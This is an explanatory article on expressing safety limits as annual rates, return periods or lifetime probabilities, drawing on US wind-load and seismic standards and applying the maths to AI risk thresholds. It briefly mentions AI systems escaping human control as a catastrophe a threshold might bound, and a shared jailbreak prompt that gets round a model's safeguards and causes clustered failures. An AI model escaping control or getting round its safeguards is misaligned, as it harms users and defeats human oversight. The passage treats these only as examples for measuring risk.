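# Stating AI safety thresholds as lifetime probabilities or as return periods

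## Annual rates, return periods and lifetime probabilities

A safety threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. Engineers and regulators state such limits in two main forms. One is a rate, such as a chance per year, per flight-hour or per use, which can also be inverted and stated as a return period, such as "once in 700 years". The other is the probability that the harm happens at least once during the service life of a building, dam or machine. Civil engineers have worked with such rates for about a century. Numerical limits of either kind are still uncommon in AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes current thresholds as largely qualitative or capability-based, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts them with the limits per flight-hour in US aviation and per plant-year in the British nuclear industry.

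One of the exceptions shows why the form matters. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on risk management for high-risk AI, gives an example limit of 1 in 100,000 for "widespread loss of control", in which AI systems escape human control and might cause human extinction or another catastrophe. If this limit applies to each year and the systems stay in use for ten years, it allows a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of at least one such event over the decade. If it applies to the decade as a whole, it allows only about 1 in a million for each year. A limit on the whole period of use is therefore ten times stricter than the same limit applied annually over ten years, and fifty times stricter over fifty years.

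### The three quantities

The annual exceedance probability is the chance that wind, water or harm exceeds a given level at least once in a year. The return period, T, also called the mean recurrence interval by engineers, is one divided by that probability, in years. *Design Life Level* (Rootzén and Katz, 2013), a paper on flood and weather risk in a changing climate, gives the example of Dutch dikes, where water exceeds the 10,000-year flood level once in 10,000 years on average, so the chance in any one year is 1 in 10,000.

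The lifetime exceedance probability, P, is the chance of at least one exceedance during the whole period of use. Hydrologists often call it the "risk of failure". The calculation usually covers the design life, which is the period of use that the designers assumed. This is often 50 years, though many structures last longer. The exposure window is a more general term for the time, or number of uses, to which a probability applies.

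The term "return period" is older than the extreme value theory now used with it. Kottegoda (1980), in *Statistical treatment of floods*, traces the term to the American engineer Weston Fuller. When Fuller's paper on flood flows was published (Fuller (1914)), most engineers still used formulas that estimated the largest flood to expect but not its frequency. In the 1940s the statistician Emil Gumbel connected the return period to extreme value theory, which he applied to floods. Benson (1962), in *Evolution of Methods for Evaluating the Occurrence of Floods*, describes Gumbel's method as widely used by then.

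### Converting one form into the other

Take a flood level with a return period of T years and a structure that stands for N years. In any one year the chance that the water stays below the level is 1 − 1/T. For a 100-year flood that is 99%. If one year has no bearing on the next, the chances multiply, so two quiet years in a row have a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, and N quiet years have a probability of (1 − 1/T)^N. The only alternative to N quiet years is at least one flood. Hence:

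P = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^N

*Lost in Load Factors?* (Zhou and Fong, 2026) applies the formula to the wind speed that US engineers use for ordinary buildings. That speed has a return period of 700 years, so the chance that wind exceeds it is about 0.14% in any one year and 6.9% over a building life of 50 years.

Designers may also start from the other end, with a lifetime probability that they are willing to accept and a number of years, and look for the return period that fits. The algebra is short. Subtract P from 1 to get the chance of N quiet years, take the Nth root to get the chance of one quiet year, subtract that from 1 to get the annual exceedance probability, and invert:

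T = 1 / (1 − (1 − P)^(1/N))

Rootzén and Katz calculate that a 5% chance over 50 years corresponds to a return period of 975 years, and a 1% chance to 4,975 years. Dividing 50 years by the probability gives 1,000 and 5,000 years, which is close enough for most purposes. The approximation is poor when the accepted probability is large. For a 50% chance over 50 years, division gives 100 years, but the return period is about 73.

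There is also an approximation that does away with the power. When T is large, the natural logarithm of 1 − 1/T is very nearly −1/T, so that (1 − 1/T)^N is very nearly e^(−N/T), and

P ≈ 1 − e^(−N/T)

For the 700-year wind over 50 years, the approximation gives 6.89% and the exact formula gives 6.90%. It is poor for a two-year event over two years (63% against an exact 75%), but safety thresholds seldom concern events that common. The approximation is handy because it depends only on N/T, the ratio of the time span to the return period, so a 100-year event over 10 years and a 10,000-year event over 1,000 years have nearly the same probability. The expression is exact if the event can occur at any moment, at a constant hazard rate of 1/T. The hazard rate is the chance of the event per unit of time or use, given that it has not happened yet.

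### A T-year event within T years

When N equals T, the approximation becomes 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, so a 100-year flood has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a given century. The exact value varies slightly with T, from 65% for a 10-year event to 63.4% for a 100-year event. *Wind and Wave Extremes over the World Oceans from Very Large Ensembles* (2014) derives the 63% using only the rank order of the highest values, so it holds for any statistical distribution of winds or waves. The same derivation shows that a dataset equivalent to 229 years still has about a 10% chance of containing no 100-year event, which is a difficulty for anyone estimating return levels from records.

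A return period is an average waiting time. Zhou and Fong list as a common misconception the idea that a "700-year event" comes once every 700 years. Individual waits vary widely. For a 100-year event the mean wait is 100 years, but half of all waits end within 69 years, and a few very long ones raise the mean. The chance of the event also doesn't rise as quiet years pass, so after 99 years without one, the chance in the hundredth year is still 1%.

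Hydrologists disagree about whether to keep the term "return period". Stedinger, Vogel and Foufoula-Georgiou, in *Frequency Analysis of Extreme Events*, a handbook chapter, suggest stating plain odds instead, such as a value with a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded each year. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) points to a more basic criticism, that return-period language can obscure the risk of failure over a design life. Volpi, Fiori and colleagues (2015), in *Hundred years of return period*, grant that the probability of failure can be the more appropriate measure, but think it may be harder to understand than a term practitioners use routinely. Familiarity is a fair reason to keep the term, but plain odds are hardly less simple than "100-year flood" and much harder to mistake for a timetable. The reader still has to know N and calculate the lifetime probability from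 the annual odds.

### At least one event, and how many events

The expected number of events is the average count in the exposure window, which is N/T when the annual probability is constant. It is easy to confuse with P because the two are almost equal when both are small. As the window grows, the expected number rises further above P and, unlike a probability, can exceed one. The figures below use the exponential approximation and take a 1,000-year event as the example.

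| N/T | Window for a 1,000-year event | Expected number of events | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 years | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 100 years | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1,000 years | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 10 | 10,000 years | 10 | 99.995% | 99.95% |

In the third row, the average can be one event despite a 37% chance of none because some periods have more than one. Kottegoda explains this with an imaginary 10,000-year record of independent floods. About 37 of the 100 centuries would have no 100-year flood, about 37 would have exactly one, and about 26 would have two or more.

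A threshold should limit either the expected number of events or the chance of at least one, depending on the harm. If a flood does damage that the owner can repair, each further flood adds to the repair costs, so the expected number is the more useful measure. If the first event is a catastrophe, later ones hardly matter, and the chance of at least one is the better measure. Rootzén and Katz object on these grounds to a definition from earlier climate research, which sets the 100-year level so that the expected number of exceedances in the next 100 years is one. That definition allows a 63% chance of at least one exceedance in that period, which they call completely unacceptable where an exceedance leads to a catastrophe.

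The annual exceedance probability is the chance of at least one event in a year, so a year with five floods counts the same as a year with one. This makes no practical difference for rare events. But if an event happens three times a year on average, the annual exceedance probability is 95% and its inverse is about 1.05 years, while the average gap between events is four months. A return period calculated from annual probabilities can never be shorter than one year, so the average number of events per year is a safer figure for frequent events.

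### Independence and stationarity

The conversion formula assumes that the years are independent, because it multiplies the yearly chances together, and that the hazard rate stays constant, because it uses the same 1/T for every year. The second assumption is called stationarity.

The expected number is the more robust of the two measures. Stedinger and colleagues state that the expected number of T-year events in T years is exactly one if the distribution of floods does not change over the period. They assume independence only for the waiting time and the chance of no event. Relatedly, Volpi and colleagues prove that the average gap between events remains the inverse of the exceedance probability even when the process is correlated in time.

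Correlation changes how the gaps spread around that average, because dangerous events come in bunches, with short gaps inside a bunch and long ones between bunches. Volpi and colleagues work this out for a simple model in which each time step depends on the one before. In the most strongly correlated case (a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring steps), the chance of another event within one return period of the last one rises from about 63% to about 90%. But correlation lowers the chance of at least one event in a period that starts at an arbitrary moment. If 100-year floods always came in pairs, in two consecutive years, with a new pair every 200 years on average, the annual probability would still be 1% and a century would still have one flood year on average. The chance of at least one flood in a given century would drop to about 40%, though, because the floods would fall in fewer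 centuries.

How much this matters depends on the process. In the model of Volpi and colleagues, the effect is negligible at low correlations, becomes strong above roughly 0.5, and fades for very rare events. They warn that the fading may be partly due to their assumption of a bell-shaped distribution, and that other distributions could show larger differences. To account for correlation, they propose an "equivalent return period", the length of time over which the correlated process has the same probability of failure as an independent one has over T years. AI failures could well cluster in time. If one user finds a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards and posts it online, a service may go from no failures in a month to thousands in a day.

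Gumbel (1941) explicitly stated the stationarity condition in *The Return Period of Flood Flows*, in a passage that Volpi and colleagues quote with approval. The climate and the river basin must not change in any important way during the years of observation or the years to which the forecast applies. Rising seas break this condition on the coast, so each year there needs its own probability in the product.

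### Flights, hours and queries

The derivation also works for intervals other than a year. *Buffered environmental contours* (2019), a paper on structural design, divides time into intervals of any chosen length and defines the return period as the expected number of intervals up to the first failure, which is again one divided by the probability of failure per interval. The interval can be a flight, an hour of operation or a query to an AI model, as long as N and T are in the same unit.

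*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, which is a return period of a billion flight-hours. An aircraft that flies 60,000 hours before it retires, with a risk exactly at the limit, has a lifetime probability of such a failure of about 1 in 17,000. For a fleet of a thousand such aircraft, the exposure window is 60 million hours and the chance of at least one such failure is about 6%. The rate is the same in both cases, but the second calculation covers the exposure of the whole fleet instead of one aircraft.

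Suppose that an AI model fails dangerously once in a million queries, independently and at a constant rate. The chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10,000 queries and 63% over a million. Over ten million queries, a failure is almost certain and the expected number is ten. How alarming this rate sounds in calendar time depends on traffic. A million queries take about a century at 27 a day, which makes the failure a "100-year event", but only ten days at 100,000 a day. A threshold stated in years therefore depends on a forecast of use. A lifetime probability depends on the total number of queries, which is also unknown for an AI service with no fixed end date.

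## Wind loads in US building standards

US wind standards state their limits both as lifetime probabilities and as return periods, which they can do because they assume a fixed period of use, nearly always 50 years. The main standard is ASCE 7, which the American Society of Civil Engineers revises every few years. It gains legal force through building codes. The 2024 International Building Code, a model on which states and cities base their own codes, refers to the wind provisions of the 2022 edition, ASCE 7-22, according to *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures*, a fact sheet from FEMA, the US disaster agency.

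### The four risk categories

ASCE 7 sorts buildings into four risk categories according to the danger to people if the building fails. Each category has its own map, where the designer looks up the wind speed for the site. The descriptions and return periods below follow a slide presentation by ASCE (2021). The chances come from the conversion formula with N = 50. The wind speeds are for three-second gusts 33 feet above open ground and come from American Legal Publishing's *Basic design wind speed*, a table in New York City's building code.

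| Risk category | Buildings | Return period | Chance in one year | Chance in 50 years | Design gust, New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low hazard to life if they fail | 300 years | 0.33% | 15% | 110 mph |
| II | Most homes and commercial buildings | 700 years | 0.14% | 6.9% | 117 mph |
| III | Substantial risk to life if they fail | 1,700 years | 0.06% | 2.9% | 127 mph |
| IV | Essential facilities | 3,000 years | 0.03% | 1.7% | 132 mph |

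The notes on the ASCE maps give the return period, the annual probability and the 50-year probability together. New York's table also has the 50-year probabilities, though it gives 1.6% for category IV, where the exact value is 1.65%.

Wind speed rises slowly with the return period. In New York, the 3,000-year gust is only 20% faster than the 300-year gust. Wind pressure grows with the square of the speed, so a category IV building must withstand 44% more pressure than a category I building of the same shape. Its chance of facing a gust above its design speed within 50 years is about a ninth as high.

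Standards use much shorter return periods for milder harms. For the sideways sway of a building's frame, Zhou and Fong report that ASCE 7 and steel-design guidance recommend a 10-year or 25-year wind. In Boston, the 10-year gust is about 74 mph, compared with the 124 mph gust used to design a category III building for strength. A 10-year wind has a 99.5% chance of occurring within 50 years, which is acceptable if the result is some discomfort or a cracked partition.

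### How engineers arrived at 700 years

Until 2010 the standard had a single map, which showed the 50-year wind. Designers calculated the pressure from that wind and multiplied it by a load factor of 1.6. For category III buildings they multiplied it again by an "importance factor" of 1.15. Zhou and Fong show what these multipliers amount to in years, using a relation that Peterka and Shahid fitted in 1998 to wind records from places without hurricanes:

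V_T / V_50 = 0.36 + 0.1 ln(12T)

Here V_T is the wind speed with a return period of T years. Pressure rises with the square of speed, so a pressure 1.6 times higher requires a speed about 1.26 times higher. Setting the left-hand side to that ratio gives a T of about 700 years. Using both multipliers gives close to 1,700 years.

Li (2022), in *Design Wind Speed for Buildings and Facilities With Non-Standard Design Life*, also traces the 700-year return period to an earlier study, which derived it from the factored 50-year wind in an average American wind climate. The equivalent calculation for Canada gives about 500 years. The 7% probability over 50 years therefore looks like a by-product of engineers working out which return period matched the loads they already used.

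The 2010 edition replaced the single map with separate maps of the 300-, 700- and 1,700-year winds. STRUCTURE magazine's *Frequently Asked Wind Questions* explains that the old importance factors would have had to differ between hurricane and non-hurricane zones, and even along the hurricane coast, to provide equal risk. The rarest winds exceed the 50-year wind by more on a hurricane coast than inland, so the same multiplier corresponds to a shorter return period on the coast. A map of the 700-year wind keeps the return period the same everywhere.

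*Risk-Informed Mean Recurrence Intervals for Updated Wind Maps in ASCE 7-16* (McAllister, Wang and Ellingwood, 2018) then checked the return periods against the chance that a structure fails. ASCE 7 sets targets for this chance as a reliability index, the margin between strength and load in standard deviations. The slide deck *ASCE 7-16 Wind Provisions Changes Affecting the Design Provisions* (2019) lists the targets as 2.5, 3.0, 3.25 and 3.5 for categories I to IV. If the margin is normally distributed, an index of 3.0 over 50 years means a failure probability of about 0.13%, roughly a fiftieth of the 6.9% chance that the wind exceeds the design speed.

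The gap exists because a building does not collapse as soon as the wind passes its design speed. *Mean Recurrence Intervals of Failure Wind Loads*, by Duthinh, Main and colleagues, cites the commentary to the 2005 standard. According to the commentary, the wind that reaches design strength has a return period of 500 years or somewhat more, but engineered structures are not expected to fail at that speed, partly because designers already discount the strength of their materials.

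McAllister, Wang and Ellingwood confirmed the three existing return periods and recommended 3,000 years for category IV, which had shared the 1,700-year map with category III. Their result relies on recent wind-tunnel tests that better estimated how much reliability improves because the strongest wind seldom strikes a building from its weakest side. Analyses in the early 1980s had suggested that structures were less reliable against wind than against gravity loads, and McAllister and colleagues say the resulting controversy was unresolved until their study. With the new estimate, they found the two reliabilities comparable. They claim this only for regions outside the hurricane zone, so it remains unclear whether buildings on the Gulf and Atlantic coasts meet the same targets.

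### Construction sites

A building is under construction for a few years at most, so the chance of a wind stronger than the 700-year wind during that time is far below the 6.9% chance for the finished building over 50 years. ASCE 37, a guideline for structures under construction, lowers the design wind so that the chance of exceeding it during construction roughly equals the finished building's chance over 50 years.

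For a category II building that takes five years to build, a 6.9% chance over that time corresponds to a return period of about 70 years, since 5/70 equals 50/700. By the Peterka and Shahid relation, the 70-year wind is 0.82 times as fast as the 700-year wind.

ASCE 37 requires more than this match. Its factor for work lasting two to five years is 0.9, which corresponds, by the same relation, to a wind with a return period of about 200 years. *Wind Loads on Temporary Structures*, a guide from the consultancy S. K. Ghosh Associates, also lists the factors for shorter periods. The return periods and chances below come from applying the relation to each factor, using the longest period in each row.

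| Construction period | Factor on wind speed | Return period of the reduced wind | Chance of exceedance during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under six weeks | 0.75 | about 30 years | 0.4% |
| Six weeks to one year | 0.80 | about 55 years | 1.8% |
| One to two years | 0.85 | about 105 years | 1.9% |
| Two to five years | 0.90 | about 200 years | 2.5% |
| Finished building, 50 years | 1.00 | 700 years | 6.9% |

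Much of the margin comes from using one factor for the whole country. According to Li, the factors are based on a 1995 study by Rosowsky, who calculated the matching reduction at a few hundred weather stations and took the smallest. Where wind speeds vary little from year to year, a 70-year wind is almost as strong as a 700-year wind, so the reduction has to be small. Sites with more variable winds get the same factor and so have a lower chance of exceedance. The six-week figure also assumes that strong winds are equally likely all year. Li finds that in Canada the 50-year wind speed for July alone is about 0.70 times the all-year value, compared with 0.91 times for January.

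Other rules for short exposures follow different principles. Outside the windiest hurricane areas, the US Defense Department allows a factor of 0.78 for buildings meant to last less than five years. By the same relation, this is about a 43-year wind, which has an 11% chance of being exceeded in five years. The department therefore accepts a higher chance than the 6.9% for permanent buildings. The European code prescribes a return period of 2 years for construction lasting up to three days, 5 years for up to three months and 10 years for up to one year, with no reduction for longer construction. Li could find no explanation of how its drafters chose these periods.

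Australia's standard for temporary structures uses the same probability however short the period. A permanent building that holds fewer than 300 people must withstand a wind with a 1 in 500 chance of occurring in a year, while a temporary one that stands for a week must withstand a wind with a 1 in 500 chance of occurring in that week. Li objects that the physical meaning of such a figure is unclear. A touring stage that goes up somewhere new every week, for instance, meets the limit each time but has about a 10% chance over the year of facing a wind stronger than the one it was designed for.

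Matching lifetime probabilities leads to a similar problem. Suppose a firm completes ten five-year projects in a row, each with a 6.9% chance of exceedance. Over the 50 years, the chance of at least one exceedance is 51%, because the firm has designed for a 70-year wind throughout. Its workers face ten times the annual chance of exceedance that the occupants of a finished building do. This is defensible only if a short exposure justifies a higher annual risk to people, and workers who move from one site to the next are exposed for longer than a single project.

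A temporary structure can be taken down before high winds arrive, which these calculations leave out. S. K. Ghosh Associates quote an engineer, Gorlin, who points out that people routinely put up tents and shade structures that could not survive the code's winds, watch the forecast and nearly always take them down in time. For larger structures, Gorlin recommends setting a wind speed at which the crew must act, and having enough people and time to dismantle the structure safely. Safety then depends on the forecast and the crew as well as on the design wind.

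### A 50-year limit for liquefied gas plants

The US wind-load rule for plants that handle liquefied natural gas, section 193.2067 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), uses a probability over 50 years and does not mention a return period. ASCE 7 applies to factory-built tanks of up to 70,000 gallons. For everything else, the designer can assume a sustained wind of at least 150 mph, or a lower speed if the regulator accepts the evidence for it. Alternatively, the designer can use the combination of wind speed and duration that is worst for the structure and has a "probability of exceedance in a 50-year period of 0.5 percent or less". FindLaw's *§ 49.193.2067 Wind forces* (2025) has the same wording.

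Engineers convert the 0.5% chance into a return period. ASCE's *Wind Hazard Maps for Long Return Periods*, an appendix to ASCE 7-22, equates it with a 10,000-year wind, and the exact conversion gives 9,975 years. The 0.5% chance is about one-fourteenth of the chance for an ordinary building.

The designer may use the probability option only if adequate wind data exist and the statistical method is reliable. Otherwise, the 150 mph wind speed applies. This condition is sensible because 10,000 years is far longer than any wind record, and it spares the designer from defending an estimate based on poor data.

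In 2023 an engineer at CH-IV International asked the regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), whether a larger plant could instead use whichever edition of ASCE 7 the state's building code required. PHMSA's *Interpretation Response #PI-23-0009* rejects this. Designers may use ASCE 7 to help calculate the forces, but only with wind speeds at least as high as those in the federal rule.

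The limit is worded as a lifetime probability but works in practice as an annual rate. The 50 years are the same for every plant, so one that closes after 25 years and one that runs for 80 have the same design wind, as they would under a 10,000-year return period. The two wordings would lead to different designs if each operator had to use the plant's own planned life instead of 50 years, or if the wind climate changed during the 50 years.

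Limits this strict also exist where only property is at stake. Zhou and Fong calculate that the insurer FM Global's requirements for roofs and cladding correspond to a wind with a return period of about 8,800 years. FM Global applies them to buildings in every risk category because it aims to prevent insured losses.

### Fifty years as a convention

Most buildings have no planned end date. Hintermaier and Lin (2024) note in *An Investigation of Climate Change Effects on Design Wind Speeds* that American designers often do not consider service life. ASCE 7-22 uses a default service life of 50 years, and engineers generally assume that structures function for 50 to 75. The European code uses 15 to 25 years for farm buildings, 50 for ordinary buildings, and 120 for monumental buildings and highway bridges.

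Actual service lives vary far more, from about 20 years to more than 100 in studies that Li cites. Meguro, Briones and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Sea Level Rise-Adjusted Design Flood Elevation for Buildings*, cite an average of 80 years, and possibly 130 for American housing. A category II building has a 2.8% chance of experiencing wind above its design speed over 20 years, about 11% over 80 years and 17% over 130.

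An 80-year building would need a design wind with a return period of about 1,120 years to keep the lifetime chance of exceeding it at 6.9%. By the Peterka and Shahid relation, this wind is only about 4% faster than the 700-year wind and exerts about 8% more pressure. The correction for a longer life is therefore fairly small, but the designer would have to know the service life in advance.

The annual rate does not depend on this guess. If the climate is stable and the house has kept its strength, a family that moves into a 60-year-old house faces the same 1 in 700 chance each year as the first owners did. The lifetime figure matters more to someone responsible for a building over its whole life, or to a city that expects to keep its buildings for a century.

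Climate change makes the choice between the two forms matter for the design itself. Hintermaier and Lin simulated tropical storms on the US Gulf and Atlantic coasts under a high-emissions scenario, in which the chance of exceeding a given wind speed rises over the century. They therefore calculated the lifetime probability from a separate chance for each year:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

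They then looked for the wind speed that keeps P at the level the current standard implies, such as 3% over 50 years for category III. A building designed for that speed meets the lifetime limit, but in its last years the annual chance may be higher than the 1 in 1,700 that the standard now sets. A more cautious designer could apply the annual limit to the worst year, usually the last, and pay for a stronger building.

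The study projects that if designers keep using the current maps, category III structures in up to 26% of the counties studied would be at least as likely to face winds above their design speed during their lifetime as category I structures are meant to be. Among coastal counties, the share is up to 54%. Both figures are the highest across several combinations of construction year and service life, and both assume the high-emissions scenario.

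### Errors in the estimated wind speeds

No weather station has close to 700 years of records. In *Maps of Non-hurricane Non-tornadic Wind Speeds With Specified Mean Recurrence Intervals* (2015), Pintar, Simiu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the strongest gusts at each of 575 stations with at least 15 years of service. They then extrapolated it to return periods of up to 100,000 years and smoothed the results across the country.

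The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in such an estimate, grows with the return period. For winds other than hurricanes, ASCE gives these ranges:

| Return period | Standard error of the wind speed |
|---|---|
| 700 years | 7 to 9 mph |
| 3,000 years | 9 to 11 mph |
| 10,000 years | 10 to 13 mph |
| 100,000 years | 13 to 16 mph |

Because wind speed rises so slowly with the return period, these errors produce large errors in probability, even though they are small relative to speeds of over 100 mph. If the estimated 700-year gust at a site is 110 mph with a standard error of 8 mph, then by the Peterka and Shahid relation the true return period of a 110 mph wind could be about 280 to 1,750 years within one standard error either way. The chance of exceeding 110 mph in 50 years would be between about 3% and 16%, which is nearly the whole range from category III to category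 I. For a 10,000-year wind at the same site, with an error of 11.5 mph, the range is about 2,700 to 37,000 years.

The four categories are still useful, because an error at one site probably shifts all four maps in the same direction. A hospital will be designed for a stronger wind than the house next door even if both estimates are too low. But the errors make the absolute probabilities less reliable. "7% in 50 years" is a best estimate with a wide margin of error, and the margin for the gas plants' 0.5% is even wider.

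The published standard errors may also be too small. Pintar and colleagues held the shape of the distribution's upper tail fixed when they calculated them, and made separate sets of maps for three possible shapes. The choice of shape matters most at the longest return periods, where there are no observations to test it.

Knowledge of hurricane winds is weaker. ASCE acknowledges that nobody formally studied the uncertainty in its hurricane maps, though it expects errors similar to those elsewhere for return periods beyond about 1,000 years. The maps do include an allowance for errors in the model of wind inside a storm, which raises the speeds for long return periods by roughly 10%.

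Map revisions give some idea of how much an estimated wind speed can change. FEMA's *Highlights of Significant Changes to the Wind Load Provisions of ASCE 7-22* (2022) reports that the category II wind speed for Destin, Florida, rose from 142 mph in the 2016 edition to 152 mph in the 2022 edition. This raises the design pressure by about 15%, although the return period is 700 years in both editions. According to the newer map, a building there designed for 142 mph has more than a 7% chance of experiencing a stronger wind within 50 years.

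## Earthquake maps and the chance of collapse

American earthquake engineers usually state the hazard as a probability over 50 years, such as "2% in 50 years". Since the 2010 edition of the ASCE 7 standard, its earthquake maps have been meant to give ordinary buildings the same chance of collapsing everywhere, 1% in 50 years, while the chance of exceeding the mapped shaking varies from place to place. On the wind maps in the same standard, buildings in one risk category have the same chance everywhere of facing a wind above the design speed.

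### From 475 years to 2,475 years

Earlier maps fixed the chance of the shaking itself, first at 10% and then at 2% in 50 years. The conversion formula with N = 50 gives the return periods:

| Chance in 50 years | Chance in one year | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21% | 475 years |
| 2% | 0.04% | 2,475 years |

The *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* (2019) describes how engineers arrived at these figures. It comes from the Building Seismic Safety Council, the membership body that sets the rules for the maps. In 1971 an earthquake in San Fernando, California, damaged many modern buildings that met the building code. Engineers then drew up new provisions based on shaking with a 10% chance in 50 years. They based that figure largely on how often big earthquakes were thought to strike the western states.

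Big earthquakes are rarer in the centre and east of the country, but they do happen, as at New Madrid, Missouri, in 1811–12. When the council revised the maps in the 1990s, scientists estimated that only a return period of more than 2,000 years would cover the shaking from a repeat of those earthquakes. The committee also had in mind the Armenian earthquake of 1988, which killed an estimated 25,000 to 50,000 people. But near the active faults of the West, shaking with a 2,000-year return period is extremely strong. Western engineers thought it unreasonable to make owners pay for protection against it, and considered a return period of about 500 years appropriate.

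The committee wanted a single return period for the whole country, to be fair and practical. It chose 2% in 50 years, with a cap on the mapped shaking near very active faults. It set the design forces at two-thirds of the mapped level because engineers believed a typical building could survive about 1.5 times its design shaking.

### Equal shaking and unequal collapse

For real buildings, a 2% chance that shaking will exceed the mapped level does not mean a 2% chance of collapse everywhere. It would if every building collapsed as soon as the shaking passed that level, and never before. Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007) explain why real buildings differ in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*.

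Nobody knows exactly how much shaking a building can take, partly because construction and materials vary in quality. Two earthquakes with the same peak effect on a building can also shake it in different patterns, and only one of them may bring it down. Simulations of typical buildings that met the code suggested about a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped level of shaking. Most buildings would therefore survive somewhat stronger shaking, and a few would collapse in weaker shaking.

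The chance of collapse therefore depends on how often each level of shaking occurs. A site's hazard curve gives the annual chance of exceeding each level. The 2% maps used only one point on each curve. Two sites can share that point but have very different chances of weaker or stronger shaking.

Luco and colleagues compared a site in the San Francisco Bay Area with one in Memphis, Tennessee, near the New Madrid faults. For low, stiff buildings, the mapped levels were similar, at 1.38g and 1.29g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Yet the calculated chance of collapse over 50 years was 1.1% in the Bay Area and 0.7% in Memphis, mainly because the hazard curves had different shapes. The chance of collapse differed almost fourfold between some other places in the country.

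### Calculating the chance of collapse

Luco and colleagues proposed starting from the chance of collapse and working back to the shaking, and ASCE 7-10 adopted the idea. The calculation needs a second curve, called a fragility curve, which gives the chance that a building collapses at each level of shaking. The slide presentation *Development of Risk-Targeted Earthquake Ground Motions for use in ASCE 7* (Luco, 2011) gives the two numbers that define the curve in the standard: a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped level, and a standard deviation of 0.6 in the logarithm of the building's strength. A building on this curve has a 50% chance of collapse at about 2.2 times the mapped level.

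The engineer multiplies the annual chance of each level of shaking by the chance of collapse at that level, and adds up the products:

annual chance of collapse = sum of (annual chance of the shaking × chance of collapse in that shaking)

With smooth curves the sum becomes an integral. The engineer then converts the annual chance into a chance over 50 years.

In a simplified example, two sites, A and B, both have a mapped level of 1.0g, and strong shaking comes in only three strengths. Shaking above the mapped level has the same annual chance at both sites, 0.04% in total, or 2% in 50 years. Weaker shaking, of 0.75g, occurs once in 400 years at A but once in 2,000 years at B. The chances of collapse come from the curve in ASCE 7-10.

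| Shaking | Chance of collapse if it occurs | Annual chance of shaking, A | Annual chance of collapse, A | Annual chance of shaking, B | Annual chance of collapse, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75g | 4% | 0.25% | 0.0100% | 0.05% | 0.0020% |
| 1.25g | 18% | 0.03% | 0.0054% | 0.03% | 0.0054% |
| 2.0g | 45% | 0.01% | 0.0045% | 0.01% | 0.0045% |
| Total | | | 0.0199% | | 0.0119% |

Over 50 years, the chance of collapse is 1.0% at A and 0.6% at B. Site A meets the target, but buildings at B are stronger than it requires, so the engineer tries a lower mapped level for B. A lower level means weaker buildings, which shifts the whole fragility curve, so the engineer has to repeat the calculation. With a mapped level of 0.9g, the 50-year chance is about 0.75%. With 0.78g, which is 22% below the original level, the chances of collapse in the three strengths of shaking rise to 9%, 31% and 61%, and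 the 50-year chance reaches 1.0%.

For the two real sites, Luco and colleagues calculated an increase from 1.38g to 1.44g in the Bay Area and a decrease from 1.29g to 1.04g in Memphis.

In this example, exceedance and collapse are only loosely connected. Half of the chance of collapse at A comes from shaking below the mapped level, and when shaking exceeds that level, the building survives about three times out of four. A limit on how often shaking exceeds a design level therefore controls the chance of collapse only as far as someone has worked out the link between the two. There is a similar gap between capabilities and harm where AI companies use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for harm.

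Working out the link requires more assumptions. Luco and colleagues treat the years as independent, which they admit is not entirely accurate, partly because a badly built house stays badly built from one year to the next. They also use one fragility curve for every kind of building. In their tests, changing the curve's spread between 0.6 and 1.0 made little difference to the maps overall, but the maps were more sensitive to the assumed 10% chance of collapse at the mapped level. The 1% target is better read as a consistent yardstick for comparing sites than as a forecast of how many buildings will collapse.

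### Where the 1% came from

Luco and colleagues chose a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years because it was roughly the average under the existing maps in the western states, outside the capped areas. The 700-year wind was also based on existing practice.

A common chance of collapse also addressed a complaint from the Southeast. According to the Building Seismic Safety Council, some cities there had refused to adopt the 2% maps because the mapped shaking was comparable to California's, even though people believed the risk from damaging earthquakes was much lower. The cities complained that they had to design for a lower risk than California did. The change allowed lower design forces in the Southeast and left most western forces about the same.

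The target could also have been stated as an annual rate of about 1 in 5,000, and Luco and colleagues point out that choosing between the two forms does not affect the mapped shaking. Switching the target from shaking to collapse, however, changed the design forces in some cities by a fifth or more.

A target for collapse is also easier to compare with other dangers. *Risk Targeted Hazard Spectra for Seismic Design in New Zealand* (2021), a conference talk, argues that such targets let a building code be consistent with other risks to life, and give the public a say in how buildings should perform. But the older approach, equal chances of shaking, is simpler to explain, and at a workshop the council held in 2017, one group of participants voted 14 to 2 to return to it for that reason. The other two groups voted 12 to 2 and 8 to 0 for equal chances of collapse, with many abstentions.

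### Changes on the maps

The new maps entered the model building code in 2012. NEHRP's *New "Risk-Targeted" Seismic Maps Introduced into Building Codes* (2012), a bulletin from the federal earthquake programme, reports that design forces fell by as much as 30% around New Madrid and along the coasts of South Carolina and Oregon. They changed by less than 15% in most other places, but rose by about 20% around Sacramento, California. Most of the difference came from the new target, though new earthquake data also contributed.

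For buildings in different cities to have the same chance of collapse, they must be designed for shaking with different return periods. For the slower shaking that matters most to taller buildings, Luco's slides list return periods of about 1,700 years in Memphis and St. Louis, 1,850 in Chicago and 2,130 in New York. The previous rule would have used 2,475 years for all four cities.

### Sites that miss the target

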